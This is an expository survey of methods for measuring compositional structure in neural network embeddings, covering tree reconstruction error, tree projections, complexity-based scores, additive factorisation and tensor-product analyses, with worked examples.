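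In a second game with three-letter objects, the message was too short to give each letter its own block. A regular code was still possible. It treats each letter as a base-6 digit and writes the resulting number in binary. For example, the digits 3, 5 and 4 give 3 × 36 + 5 × 6 + 4 = 142, or 10001110. This code scores 0.18. Each letter adds a fixed amount to the number, but that amount is hard to see in the binary digits.

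Anand and colleagues compare each code's score with that of a perfect code for the same game. The models' code in the first game scored 0.472, 95% of the 0.498 that a perfect code would have scored on the same objects. Without this comparison, a score of 0.47 would look mediocre. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) adds that synonyms and free word order can lower the score of a compositional language.

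Anand and colleagues also report positional disentanglement, which uses mutual information rather than distances. Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one thing gives about another. For each position in a message, the measure takes the highest mutual information with any part, subtracts the second highest, and divides by the position's total information. The score is the average over positions. For the coloured shapes, the original and stretched codes both score 1. The exchanged code scores 0.5, because knowing its first number alone gives no information about either colour or shape.

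### Rebuilding the vectors from parts

Tree reconstruction error (TRE), introduced by Andreas, measures how well an explicitly compositional model can imitate a network. The researcher supplies three things: a tree for each input that shows how its parts combine, a distance δ between representations, and a combining function, written \*. A computer then searches for one vector per basic part, η₁, η₂ and so on, such that combining them comes as close as possible to the network's own vectors. In symbols, the imitation f̂ is

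f̂(basic part i) = ηᵢ

f̂(d combined with d′) = f̂(d) \* f̂(d′)

and TRE is its average error over n inputs, using the part-vectors that make the total error smallest:

TRE = (1/n) Σ δ( f(xᵢ), f̂(dᵢ) )

where f(xᵢ) is the network's vector for input xᵢ and dᵢ is that input's tree. A low TRE means that the representations are close to compositional. Andreas proves that the error is zero for every input exactly when the network's vector for each whole equals the combination of its vectors for the parts.

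With addition as the combining function, the original code for the shapes has a TRE of 0. Red is (2, 0), square is (0, 2), and blue and circle are both (0, 0). The stretched code also has a TRE of 0, because square can become (0, 6).

The exchanged code does worse. If each vector is a sum of part-vectors, the vectors for the red square and blue circle must have the same total as those for the red circle and blue square, since both pairs contain each colour and each shape once. In the exchanged code the totals are (4, 2) and (0, 2), which are 4 apart. The errors on the four items must therefore add up to at least 4 under Euclidean distance, an average of at least 1. Using (1, 2) for both squares and (1, 0) for both circles, which ignores colour, reaches this minimum.

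An embedding can have a low TRE and still fail the shared-part criterion. Suppose the blue square is at (0, 0), the red square at (4, 0), the blue circle at (3, 2) and the red circle at (7, 2). Changing blue to red always adds (4, 0), and changing a square to a circle always adds (3, 2), so TRE is 0. But the red square is closer to the blue circle (2.24) than to the red circle (3.61), which shares its colour, because the changes from red to blue and from square to circle partly cancel out.

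| Code | Topographic similarity | TRE with addition | Red square closer to red circle than to blue circle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 1 | 0 | yes |
| shape numbers tripled | 0.56 | 0 | yes |
| changes that partly cancel | 0.29 | 0 | no |
| circles exchanged | −0.5 | 1 | no |

### Why the combining function needs limits

The exchanged code's TRE of 1 depends on using addition to combine the parts. Under the rule (1 + cs, 1 + s), which involves a multiplication, its TRE would be 0. Why, then, don't researchers let the computer search for the combining function as well?

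Andreas shows that an unlimited search would always succeed. Suppose a network represents the four shapes by the arbitrary numbers 1 to 4. We can define a function for which red \* square = 1, red \* circle = 2, blue \* square = 3 and blue \* circle = 4. This function reproduces the network's output perfectly, but it is only a lookup table. The same method works for any network if no two inputs have the same tree, so every such network would get a perfect score.

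Researchers therefore have to choose a limited kind of function in advance. It can have adjustable parameters, such as matrices that multiply the part-vectors before they are added. A high TRE then means only that this kind of function fits badly, and another kind might fit well. When the function is addition, TRE is closely related to scores for linear factorisation, which also measure how well sums of part-vectors reproduce embeddings.

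Even addition is a weak constraint when there are few combinations. Two colours and two shapes give four part-vectors to reproduce four embeddings. Ten of each give twenty part-vectors to reproduce a hundred embeddings, so a low TRE is then much stronger evidence of compositional structure.

### What Andreas found with TRE

Andreas first used TRE to track a network during training. The network was given two images that illustrated a concept, such as "digit 8 on a black background", and had to predict whether a third image fitted it. Andreas computed TRE for the network's vectors for these concepts, with addition as the combining function and one minus the cosine as the distance.

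The experiment tested an idea from information bottleneck theory, according to which networks first learn to reduce their errors and then compress their representations by discarding irrelevant details of the input. Andreas suspected that the compressed representations would be compositional. Over ten training runs, TRE did rise and fall with the mutual information between inputs and representations (r = 0.70). In the second half of each run, when compression should occur, the correlation was 0.71.

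This fits the hypothesis, but TRE and mutual information could also both fall later in training because the network discards distinctions between inputs, without the remaining structure becoming more compositional. A network that gives every input the same vector has a TRE of 0 and no mutual information. Andreas notes that both quantities were low at the start of training because the vectors did not yet distinguish the inputs well.

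The second experiment compared TRE with human ratings of how compositional noun pairs are, on a scale from 0 to 5. People gave low ratings to phrases such as "gravy train" and high ones to phrases such as "graduate student". Andreas trained 100-dimensional embeddings for words and two-word phrases on 250 million words of text, then calculated how far each phrase's vector was from the best sum of two word vectors. "Application form", "polo shirt" and "research project" had the lowest errors, and "fine line", "lip service" and "nest egg" had the highest. The rank correlation between the errors and the human ratings was −0.34. A negative correlation is expected, since less compositional phrases should have higher errors, but this one is too weak for TRE to replace human judgment on individual phrases.

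The third experiment tested the common claim that agents need a compositional language to communicate about new things. Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks. In each pair, a speaker saw two objects with two properties each and sent a short string of characters. A listener then had to reconstruct the objects from the string. A third of the possible object pairs never appeared in training.

Addition would not work here because it loses track of which colour goes with which shape. Andreas instead used

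θ \* θ′ = Aθ + Bθ′

where A and B are matrices fitted along with the part-vectors. They can move characters to different positions in the message but cannot change one character into another.

Languages with a lower TRE lost less reward on new objects compared with familiar ones (r = 0.50), but they also earned less reward overall (r = 0.57). Many of them were trivial, such as a language in which the speaker always sends the same message, which is perfectly predictable from the parts and works equally badly for new and familiar objects. Trivial languages do not fully explain the two correlations, because both persisted (r = 0.6 and r = 0.38) among pairs that earned more than half of the possible reward on new objects.

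Two of the languages show that a low TRE is not necessary for generalisation either:

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| TRE | 4.30 | 2.96 |
| reward on familiar objects | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| reward on new objects | 0.61 | 0.59 |

On this scale, replacing one character in a message counts as 2. Language A is therefore about two characters per message away from the best compositional imitation, and language B about one and a half. Messages in both languages have only four characters, so neither language is close to compositional in this sense, but the two sets of listeners did about equally well.

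### Finding the tree

TRE requires a tree for every input. Linguists disagree about the right trees for many sentences, and a network might group words in a way that no linguist has proposed. *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that finds the tree from the network.

If a network builds "red apples are delicious" from the bottom up, starting with "red apples", its vector for that phrase should not depend on the rest of the sentence. In a transformer it can, because information flows between all the words. Murty and colleagues therefore compute two vectors for every stretch of words p in a sentence S. One is the ordinary vector, v(S, p). For the other, ṽ(p), they block the flow of information from words outside the stretch. The distance between the two,

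SCI(S, p) = d( v(S, p), ṽ(p) )

is the span contextual invariance. Despite the name, a low value means that the context makes little difference. The value for a whole tree, SCI(S, T), is the sum over all the stretches that the tree treats as units, and the tree projection is the tree with the lowest sum.

In an invented example, the distances are 0.1 for "red apples", 0.5 for "apples are", 0.2 for "are delicious", 0.4 for "red apples are" and 0.5 for "apples are delicious". Single words and the whole sentence belong to every tree, so they don't affect the comparison.

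| Tree | Sum |
|---|---|
| (red apples) (are delicious) | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 |
| ((red apples) are) delicious | 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 |
| red (apples (are delicious)) | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 |
| (red (apples are)) delicious | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |
| red ((apples are) delicious) | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |

The first tree wins, and it is also the one a linguist would draw. To measure how tree-like the network is, Murty and colleagues subtract the lowest sum from the average over all trees and then average the result over sentences:

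tree score = average over S of [ mean of SCI(S, T) over all trees − lowest SCI(S, T) ]

Here the score is 0.68 − 0.3 = 0.38. Without the subtraction, a network that ignored context entirely would look perfectly tree-like, even though every tree would fit it equally well.

Murty and colleagues also prove that the total of every sentence's lowest SCI sum is an upper bound on the error of the best tree-structured imitation of the network. To prove this, they consider a tree-structured network that outputs exactly ṽ(p) for each phrase p. Its total error is the sum of the SCI values, so the best imitation's error can't be larger. The bound is exact if ṽ(p) is also the vector with the smallest total distance to the phrase's vectors in all its contexts, which was roughly true on two of their three datasets.

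The imagined network can be as large as necessary, so it could in effect store a separate vector for every phrase. Andreas warned about this kind of unlimited combining function. The tree score measures whether the vector for a phrase such as "red apples" is independent of its surroundings, but not whether the network computes that vector from "red" and "apples" in any simple way. It also doesn't compare the vector for "red apples" with the one for "red pears".

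In experiments, seven of eight small transformers became more tree-like during training. The datasets were COGS, a modified version of the string-editing language from Hupkes and colleagues, and a set of questions about US geography. On the first two datasets, the networks' trees also grew closer to the correct ones. When networks learned only to fill in missing words, their trees did not become more accurate.

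Tree scores predicted accuracy on new combinations better than ordinary test accuracy did, both on COGS and on the geography questions. This makes the scores useful for choosing between versions of a network when no test of new combinations is available. But Murty and colleagues compared versions saved at different points in training, when many things improve together, so the correlation does not show that tree-like processing caused the better generalisation.

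### Compression as a measure

*A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* proposes a measure, based on Kolmogorov complexity, that requires neither known parts nor a chosen combining function. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A thousand repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a short program can print them. For a record of 2,000 coin tosses, there is almost certainly no such program much shorter than the record itself. K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input.

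Let Z be a table of a network's vectors for many inputs. The theory assumes that the shortest program for Z first writes a "sentence" of discrete symbols for each vector, then translates the sentences into vectors. If W is the full set of sentences, compositionality is

C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W)

The program's length has four parts: the rules of the language in which the sentences are written, K(p); the sentences themselves, K(W|p); the translation rule, K(f); and corrections for whatever the rule gets wrong, K(Z|W, f). Someone who already has the sentences needs only the last two, so

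C(Z) = [ K(p) + K(W|p) + K(f) + K(Z|W, f) ] / [ K(f) + K(Z|W, f) ]

The ratio is high when the vectors vary a lot but a simple rule produces them from their parts. It falls to its lowest value, 1, when knowing the sentences doesn't help describe the vectors.

For example, suppose that each sentence has three words from a vocabulary of ten, that each vector has 30 numbers of 10 bits each, and that there are 10,000 vectors to describe. The sentences take about 100,000 bits. If each of the 1,000 possible sentences has an arbitrary vector, the translation rule is a lookup table of 1,000 × 300 = 300,000 bits. If each word instead has its own ten numbers and the vector lists them in order, the rule needs only 10 × 100 = 1,000 bits. Ignoring the few bits for everything else,

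- arbitrary vectors: C = (100,000 + 300,000) / 300,000 ≈ 1.3
- vectors built from word-vectors: C = (100,000 + 1,000) / 1,000 = 101

This deals with Andreas's problem differently. The theory allows a lookup table as a combining function but counts the table's length against the representation. The exchanged code for the coloured shapes would lose very little, because its rule needs only one extra multiplication. However, four items are far too few for the measure to be meaningful, since the choice of programming language alone can change K by more than the length of the table.

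The score also depends on the number of vectors. With 20,000 vectors instead of 10,000, the second score would nearly double, even though the code would be the same. Real vectors need corrections, which also grow with the number of vectors, so the ratio does not rise indefinitely.

The main drawback is that no program can calculate K for every object. Researchers can find short descriptions but generally can't prove that one is the shortest. The paper calculates C(Z) only for artificial representations whose generating rules are known. In these tests C(Z) rose as sentences got longer and fell as each word's vector got longer, while topographic similarity did the opposite. The paper counts this in favour of C(Z) because, in its view, a whole with more parts is more compositional and richer individual words add nothing to composition. These intuitions are reasonable, but someone who doesn't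 share them would not count the result against topographic similarity.

For trained systems, the paper uses an easier version in which the sentences are given, as they are when two networks communicate. It estimates K(Z|W) by training a model to predict each item from its sentence, one item at a time, and adding up the bits needed to correct the predictions. If a simple rule links sentences to items, the model learns it quickly and the total stays small. A language that two networks developed through ordinary training scored 1, which means that its sentences were arbitrary labels. Networks that were periodically reset and then learned from the previous generation's sentences developed a more compositional language. Topographic similarity also ranked this second language higher.

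Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, apply compression to a different question, which is how much new structure appears when two pieces of an object are put together. If the same long block of code occurs once in each of two programs, turning it into a reusable function saves nothing in either program alone, but it shortens the two combined. Their measure is

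K(m | m₁, m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the best summaries of the regularities in the two pieces and m is the best summary of the regularities in the whole. It requires no meanings, and so applies to a string or an image as well as to a representation. But someone still has to decide where to divide the object, and Elmoznino and colleagues leave open how to find its natural divisions. It is also a measure of structure within one object, so it does not show whether a network's vector for a red square reflects the redness and squareness of what it represents.

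### Choosing between the measures

The four main measures require different information and allow different kinds of combination.

| Measure | Must the parts be known? | Which combining operations does it allow? | Can one compute it exactly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| topographic similarity | yes | any, but only closeness counts | yes |
| TRE | yes, with their tree | one kind, chosen in advance | in simple cases; otherwise by approximate search |
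| tree projections | the words, but not the tree | any that ignores the surrounding words | the best tree, yes; the error of the best imitation, usually only an upper bound |
| C(Z) | no | any, but longer rules lower the score | no |

Only topographic similarity directly compares the vectors of different items, so it is the natural choice for testing whether a network places the red square near the red circle. TRE is better for testing whether the network has a reusable vector for red, as long as there are many combinations and the researcher also checks that the vectors distinguish the inputs. C(Z) comes closest to a general definition of compositional structure, but nobody can calculate it for a real network, and an estimate depends on the compression method as well as the network.

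## Do trained embeddings combine their parts in a simple way?

The best-known evidence that they do comes from arithmetic with word vectors. In the 2010s, researchers found that subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". This is what one would expect if each word's vector were the sum of one vector for rank and one for gender:

king − man + woman = (royal + male) − (common + male) + (common + female) = royal + female = queen

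*Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Kenneth Church and other critics objected that such analogies were often cherry-picked and that the method failed on many others. A few striking analogies cannot show how much of this structure a whole set of embeddings has, so measuring it requires a score that covers every combination.

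### One vector per part

Linear factorisation is the property of embeddings that are each a sum of one vector per constituent. For items with k properties,

z = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_k

where u₁ is the vector for the item's value of the first property, such as red, u₂ the vector for its value of the second, such as square, and so on.

The usual score is R², the share of the variation between embeddings that the best sums reproduce:

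R² = 1 − Σ |z − ẑ|² / Σ |z − z̄|²

Here ẑ is the best additive approximation of the embedding z, and z̄ is the average of all the embeddings. Tree reconstruction error, when addition is used to combine the parts, tests for the same structure, but it is a distance instead of a share.

Suppose a network puts the red square at (2, 2), the red circle at (2, 0) and the blue square at (0, 2). R² would be 1 if the blue circle were at (0, 0), but it falls below 1 if the blue circle is at (1, 1). When every combination occurs once, the best additive approximation for an item is the average for its colour plus the average for its shape, minus the overall average. For the red square, this is (2, 1) + (1, 2) − (1.25, 1.25) = (1.75, 1.75).

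| Item | Embedding | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| red square | (2, 2) | (1.75, 1.75) |
| red circle | (2, 0) | (2.25, 0.25) |
| blue square | (0, 2) | (0.25, 2.25) |
| blue circle | (1, 1) | (0.75, 0.75) |

Each fit is wrong by 0.25 in both numbers, so the squared errors add up to 4 × (0.25² + 0.25²) = 0.5. The squared distances from the overall average add up to 5.5, so R² is 1 − 0.5/5.5, or about 0.91.

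Despite the R² of 0.67, these embeddings fail the shared-part criterion, because the red square is now closer to the blue circle (1.41) than to the red circle (2). Four vectors drawn at random would also score 0.67 on average. The variation among four items has three independent components, for colour, shape and their interaction, and an additive fit can always match the first two. With ten colours and ten shapes, random vectors would average only 18/99, or 0.18, so an R² means little without the random baseline for the same number of colours and shapes.

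### Tensor products in recurrent networks

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) asked in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* whether trained networks had learned something like Smolensky's tensor products. A sum of tensor products also has one vector per part, where a part is a filler in a particular role, such as the digit 4 in third place. But it must build the vectors for 4 in first, second and third place from the same vector for 4.

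Researchers trained recurrent networks to compress a sequence of up to six digits into one vector and then reproduce the digits from it. They then chose a set of roles and fitted vectors for the digits and roles so that sums of their tensor products came as close as possible to the network's vectors. They passed these approximations to the half of the network that produces the digits, without retraining it, and counted how often it still got the sequence right.

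For a network that read from left to right, the imitations worked 87% of the time when a digit's role was its place from the left, and 11% when it was its place from the right. When the role combined both places, accuracy was over 99%. The combined scheme has the advantage of 21 roles for sequences of up to six digits, while the other two have six each. For a network that grouped the digits into a tree, only positions in the tree worked. A large number of roles does not guarantee a good fit, since defining a digit's role by its two neighbours failed despite allowing up to 121 roles. No scheme fitted a network that read in both directions, which itself reproduced only 83% of sequences correctly.

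The result supports Smolensky's claim that networks can have constituents of this kind, and these networks learned them without anyone building them in. We can infer less about closeness, because the imitation needed an extra matrix to convert the sum of tensor products into the network's own vectors. Such a matrix can stretch some directions more than others, so the cosines between the network's vectors need not follow the rule for tensor products.

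Networks trained on ordinary sentences had much less structure. McCoy and colleagues fitted the same kind of imitation to four sentence encoders from 2013 to 2017 and checked how often a classifier gave the same answer for the imitation as for the original. On three tasks, such as rating the sentiment of film reviews, giving every word the same role worked about as well as any other scheme. This is the same as adding up the word vectors and ignoring their order. On a fourth task, judging whether one sentence implies another, imitations that included structure matched three of the four encoders better. For one of these, agreement was 76% when roles were based on tree positions and 58% when every word had the same role. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the encoders represent a collection of words plus some incomplete information about structure.

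Researchers have since returned to the method. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) fits tensor products to several types of recurrent network and uses them to construct probes without training them. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) applies tensor products to a network's representation of a game board. The vectors for two squares have a higher cosine similarity when the squares are close together on the same row, column or diagonal. The roles therefore overlap, so moving a piece to a neighbouring square should change the representation less than moving it across the board.

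### Predicting a combination from the others

Guo and colleagues tested for additive structure by predicting embeddings. They took 2,458 requests to a digital assistant, each labelled with three or four of 47 concepts. For example, a request for an adventure film at a particular cinema in Newark has the labels genre, theatre name and location. The labels occur in 90 combinations, and they averaged the embeddings of the requests that shared each combination. They then left out one combination, fitted a vector for each concept to the other 89 averages, and added the vectors for the left-out combination's concepts to predict its average embedding.

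They measured the cosine between the predicted and actual embeddings, and how often the actual embedding was among the five closest to the prediction. As a baseline, they shuffled the labels so that concepts no longer matched their sentences. The table also gives the share of the possible improvement over that baseline, (real − shuffled) / (1 − shuffled). BERT is a text-encoding transformer that Google released in 2018, and SBERT is a version adapted to produce sentence embeddings.

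| Embeddings | Cosine, real labels | Cosine, shuffled labels | Share of possible improvement | In closest five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, untrained | 0.988 | 0.988 | 2% | 44% |
| BERT, 20,000 training steps | 0.879 | 0.772 | 47% | 55% |
| BERT, 2 million steps | 0.954 | 0.909 | 49% | 48% |
| SBERT, layer 0 | 0.889 | 0.781 | 49% | 59% |
| SBERT, layer 4 | 0.941 | 0.830 | 65% | 66% |
| SBERT, final layer | 0.776 | 0.487 | 56% | 59% |
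| OpenAI embedding model | 0.775 | 0.494 | 56% | 57% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.936 | 0.815 | 65% | 52% |

The cosines in the first column are almost useless on their own. The untrained network has the highest because its embeddings all point in nearly the same direction. Every trained network has a substantial additive component compared with the baseline.

In Guo and colleagues' results, this component grows a lot in the first 20,000 training steps but shows no clear trend afterwards, although they conclude that it grows steadily during training. They also find that it increases through SBERT's layers and then drops abruptly at the last one. That drop is real but smaller than the drop in the cosines, because the baseline falls as well.

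At SBERT's layer 0, before any transformer layers, a sentence's embedding is little more than an average of word vectors. This layer already gets about half of the possible improvement, and the actual embedding is among the closest five as often as at the final layer. Much of the additive structure may therefore come from the words that typically go with each concept, instead of from anything the network does to combine them.

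The same method gave mixed results elsewhere. Guo and colleagues predicted the average embedding of film viewers from their sex and age group with a cosine of 0.97. They also tested word2vec, the older word vectors behind many of the famous analogies, by predicting a word's embedding from its root and suffixes, such as "weightily" from "weight", "y" and "ly". The average cosine was only 0.44, though still better than with shuffled labels.

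### Invented compounds

Compound words offer a different test because only some of them mean what their parts suggest. In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the embeddings of 8,956 English compounds, including "bookstore" and "hotdog", from the embeddings of their two parts. Adding the parts gave an average cosine similarity of 0.85 for embedding models from Google and Mistral and 0.61 for one from OpenAI. The best method, a regression that weights every entry of both vectors, gave 0.92 for Google's model, 0.91 for Mistral's and 0.77 for OpenAI's. Multiplying the vectors entry by entry gave similarities near zero.

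BERT had the highest cosine for addition, 0.89, but it also gave high cosines to random pairs of compounds. Nagar and colleagues therefore judged it much less compositional than the others.

A cosine of 0.85 is less impressive than it seems, because a sum is usually closer to a phrase than either part is. If a compound had a cosine of 0.7 with each part, and the parts had a cosine of 0.4 with each other, its cosine with their sum would be

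(0.7 + 0.7) / √(2 + 2 × 0.4) ≈ 0.84

Moderate similarity to each part is enough to produce this result. The baseline of random pairs is also easy to beat, since two random compounds rarely share a part. A more informative test would check whether the prediction for "bookstore" is closer to "bookstore" than to "bookshelf".

Nagar and colleagues also joined parts at random to make 10,000 new compounds, such as "zoodough" and "widowrise". Addition predicted Mistral's embeddings of the new compounds with an average cosine of 0.86, compared with 0.85 for real ones. They infer that compositionality comes from the models' architecture, not their training.

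The experiment does not support that inference. It shows that a model doesn't need to have seen a compound in training, but the model may still have learned from other text how to represent "zoo" and "dough" and how to combine them. Separating the effects of architecture and training requires comparing trained and untrained versions of the same network. Guo and colleagues did this for BERT on sentences and found that the real and shuffled cosines were almost identical before training. However, the untrained network still placed the right combination among the closest five 44% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Random weights evidently preserve some information about the words, but training accounts for nearly all of the difference between real and shuffled cosines. BERT's own result is also a problem for the inference, because BERT is a transformer too. Nagar and colleagues acknowledge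 that they did not analyse the training data.

Another, simpler explanation for the invented compounds' high scores is that language models split unfamiliar words into shorter pieces. A model may well receive "zoodough" as something close to "zoo" followed by "dough". An embedding that averages over the pieces would then be close to the sum of the parts, whatever the compound means. This would also explain why real compounds, some with unpredictable meanings, scored about the same as invented ones.

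### When additive parts are necessary

So far the question has been whether embeddings happen to be additive. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove that under certain conditions they have to be. They consider a network with fixed embeddings and a linear classifier for each property, trained on some combinations and tested on all of them. They impose three requirements:

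- *Divisibility*: for every combination, some region of the space gets exactly that combination of labels from the classifiers.
- *Transferability*: classifiers trained on any permitted set of combinations label all combinations correctly.
- *Stability*: training on a different permitted set leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged for every input.

For the four coloured shapes, any three form a permitted set. The proof relies on a known result about gradient descent with cross-entropy loss, the usual way of training such classifiers. If a straight boundary can separate the two classes, training tends towards the separating boundary farthest from the nearest examples on each side.

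1. Train the colour classifier without the blue circle. The blue square is then the only blue example, so it is the nearest one on its side. Without the blue square, the blue circle is the nearest. Stability makes the two boundaries the same, so both blue items are equally far from it. The same goes for the red items. A shape's colour score therefore depends only on its colour, and by the same reasoning its shape score depends only on its shape.
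2. The colour boundary lies halfway between the blue square and the closest point to it on the line between the two red items. Call that point p. If the red square is instead the only red example, the boundary lies halfway between it and a point q on the line between the two blue items. Because the boundary is the same, the step from the blue square to p equals the step from q to the red square.
3. The first of these steps starts at a square, so it can only lower the score for squareness or leave it unchanged. The second ends at a square, so it can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. As the steps are equal, neither changes it. So p is the red square itself, and q is the blue square.
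4. Turning the blue square red is therefore a step straight across the colour boundary, and turning the blue circle red is the same step. This makes the embeddings additive. The step does not change the shape score, so it is at right angles to the step that changes the shape.

The codes below for the coloured shapes show what goes wrong without these properties. In each case, the colour classifier trains on everything except the blue circle.

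| Code | R² | Are colour and shape changes at right angles? | Label for the blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue circle at (0, 0) | 1 | yes | blue |
| blue circle at (1, 1) | 0.91 | no single direction for either | exactly on the boundary |
| changes that partly cancel | 1 | no | red |

The last row is the code from the discussion of tree reconstruction error, with the blue square at (0, 0), the red square at (4, 0), the blue circle at (3, 2) and the red circle at (7, 2). The boundary falls where the first number is 2, which puts the blue circle on the red side, so perfect additivity is not enough for this kind of generalisation.

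Because of the right angles in the theorem, embeddings that meet the three requirements also satisfy the shared-part criterion, at least when closeness means distance. The colour change and the shape change are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance from the red square to the blue circle is the sum of the squared lengths of the two changes. The distance from the red square to the red circle is only the length of the shape change, so the red circle is always closer.

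The theorem is narrower than the word "requires" in the title suggests. It assumes that every property has only two values, that the classifiers are linear and that training has reached its limit. Its strongest assumption is exact stability. Without it, linear classifiers can label everything correctly even when the embeddings have very little additive structure, and Uselis and colleagues construct examples where R² is as low as 0.32. The theorem also keeps the embeddings fixed and varies the data for the classifiers, whereas real networks learn their embeddings once, from one set of data. And a list of properties doesn't record which property belongs to which object. Because the theorem describes an ideal case, it doesn't imply that a network with good but imperfect generalisation must be close to additive.

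### How close image networks come

Uselis and colleagues measured how close existing networks are to this ideal. They tested CLIP and SigLIP, which both match images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. The images varied in four to seven properties, such as shape, colour, size and position.

Before calculating R², they kept only the directions that linear probes use to recognise the properties, because an image's embedding also contains much other information. They then rescaled these directions to have equal variance, a step called whitening, so that one dominant property could not hide a failure in the others. In one of their artificial examples, R² was 0.99 before whitening even though the embeddings contained no information about the second of two properties. Whitening lowered it to 0.56. In the worked example with the blue circle at (1, 1), whitening would lower R²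 from 0.91 to 0.83, because all the errors lie in the direction in which the embeddings vary least.

The pretrained networks scored about 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Sums of part-vectors therefore reproduce roughly half of the relevant variation. This is clear evidence of additive structure, but much of the variation remains unexplained.

They also took the direction from each property's average to each of its values, then averaged the absolute cosines between pairs of these directions. For two values of the same property, such as two colours, the average was 0.53 to 0.55. For values of different properties, such as a colour and a shape, it was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network.

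The figure within properties is partly a consequence of the method. Directions measured from an average tend to balance out, and for three equally distant values each pair has an absolute cosine of 0.5. The figure between properties is more informative. It is higher than the average of about 0.03 for random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, but low enough to matter for the shared-part criterion. If embeddings were perfectly additive and the changes of colour and shape had an absolute cosine of 0.1, the red square could be closer to the blue circle than to the red circle only if the change of shape was more than five times as long as the change of colour.

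Uselis and colleagues trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. Networks with a higher R² recognised the properties of unseen combinations more accurately on all three sets of images. The relationship held for many training set sizes, though it flattened where accuracy was close to perfect.

This fits the theorem, but part of the correlation may come from the method. They tested the accuracy of the same probes that determined which directions counted towards R², so poor probes could lower both numbers. They found the same trend when they replaced the trained probes with CLIP's embeddings of captions such as "a picture of a small object". This reduces the worry but doesn't remove it, because the caption embeddings then determine both the directions and the accuracy. Something else about better networks may also raise both R² and accuracy. For language, *Representational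 Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) proposes a related measure, homomorphism error, which is low when a model's internal vectors preserve the operations that combine expressions.

### Adding whole objects

The arithmetic of "king" and "queen" also works as a test for scenes. Xie, Morcos and colleagues (2022), in *COAT*, whose title stands for Compositional Object Algebra Test, used sets of four images. Adding certain objects to scene A gives scene B, and adding the same objects to scene C gives scene D. If the embeddings are additive, then B − A + C = D. The score compares the error with what a random scene would give:

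COAT = 1 − (distance from B − A + C to D) / (average distance from B − A + C to a random scene)

A network could pass by ignoring most of what is in the images. Xie and colleagues therefore first checked whether B − A + C was closer to D than to near misses, such as a scene with one object missing or recoloured, and gave no score to networks that failed.

Xie and colleagues also calculated the score for the raw pixels. When objects do not overlap, adding the same two cubes to two scenes changes the same pixels in the same way, so raw pixels score almost perfectly even though they do not represent objects. The scenes in the study mostly had objects that hide one another, which makes a high score harder to get from pixels alone. The table gives the scores out of 100. Slot attention and IODINE are networks that keep a separate block of numbers, or slot, for each object.

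| Representation | Overlapping objects |
|---|---|
| raw pixels | 75 |
| slot attention | 49 |
| slot attention, duplicate slots removed | 61 |
| slot attention, duplicate and empty slots removed | 77 |
| IODINE | 48 |

Without overlap, the pixels scored 97. Slot attention did badly even though it was very good at separating the objects in an image. It often used two slots for one object, and its empty slots contained arbitrary numbers that differed from scene to scene. Fixing both problems raised its score just above that of the pixels, but finding the empty slots required the part of the network that turns slots back into images. The vectors contained the information about objects, but simple addition did not work on them without these fixes.

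Slots can still be useful when they get a low score of this kind. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better at Compositional Generalization?* tests networks on rendered scenes with a fifth of the combinations of objects and properties held out. It finds that representations organised by object generalise better when data, diversity or computing power is limited.

Chen, Steers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Structure in Audio Representations*, found an even larger contrast for sound. They added the same sources to two different recordings and measured the cosine between the resulting changes in the embedding. Seven trained networks scored between 0.26 and 0.41, while a lower-resolution version of the recording scored 1.00. This is because sound waves add, so the recording of a mixture is already the sum of the recordings of its sources.

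Chen and colleagues also predicted each embedding from the pitch, timbre, loudness and repetition rate of its sources. The trained networks scored between 0.87 and 0.99, and the reduced recording only 0.23. This test is less strict than a sum because a small transformer combined the sources. The scores are plain cosines with no shuffled baseline, so embeddings that all pointed in nearly the same direction would score close to 1, as untrained BERT did. A plausible explanation for the reversal is that trained networks represent properties such as pitch and timbre in a form that is easy to predict, even though their embeddings no longer add up when sounds mix. The recording adds up perfectly but does not represent those properties in such a form.

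## Do networks keep track of which part goes where?

An embedding can be perfectly additive and still fail to record how its parts are arranged. A sum of word vectors does not depend on word order, so "a cat on a person" and "a person on a cat" get the same vector, and no probe, however flexible, can distinguish them.

A network could keep track of which part goes where by binding each filler to a role, as tensor products do, but a network trained on ordinary data may not learn to do this. Researchers have often tested whether networks learn it using ones that match images with captions, because the image shows which arrangement is correct.

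### Two pictures and two captions

CLIP and similar models are dual encoders. One network turns an image into a vector, another does the same for a caption, and the cosine between the two vectors measures how well the image and caption match. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tests such models on 400 items, each with two photographs and two captions that contain the same words in a different order. In one item, the captions are "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants".

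A model scores all four combinations of two pictures and two captions. It passes the text test if each picture scores higher with its own caption than with the other, and the image test if each caption scores higher with its own picture. The group score is the share of items that pass both tests, which requires both correct pairings to score higher than both incorrect ones. If the four scores were random, 4 of their 24 possible orders would meet this requirement, so the chance level is 1/6, or 16.7%. Chance is 25% for the text test and 25% for the image test.

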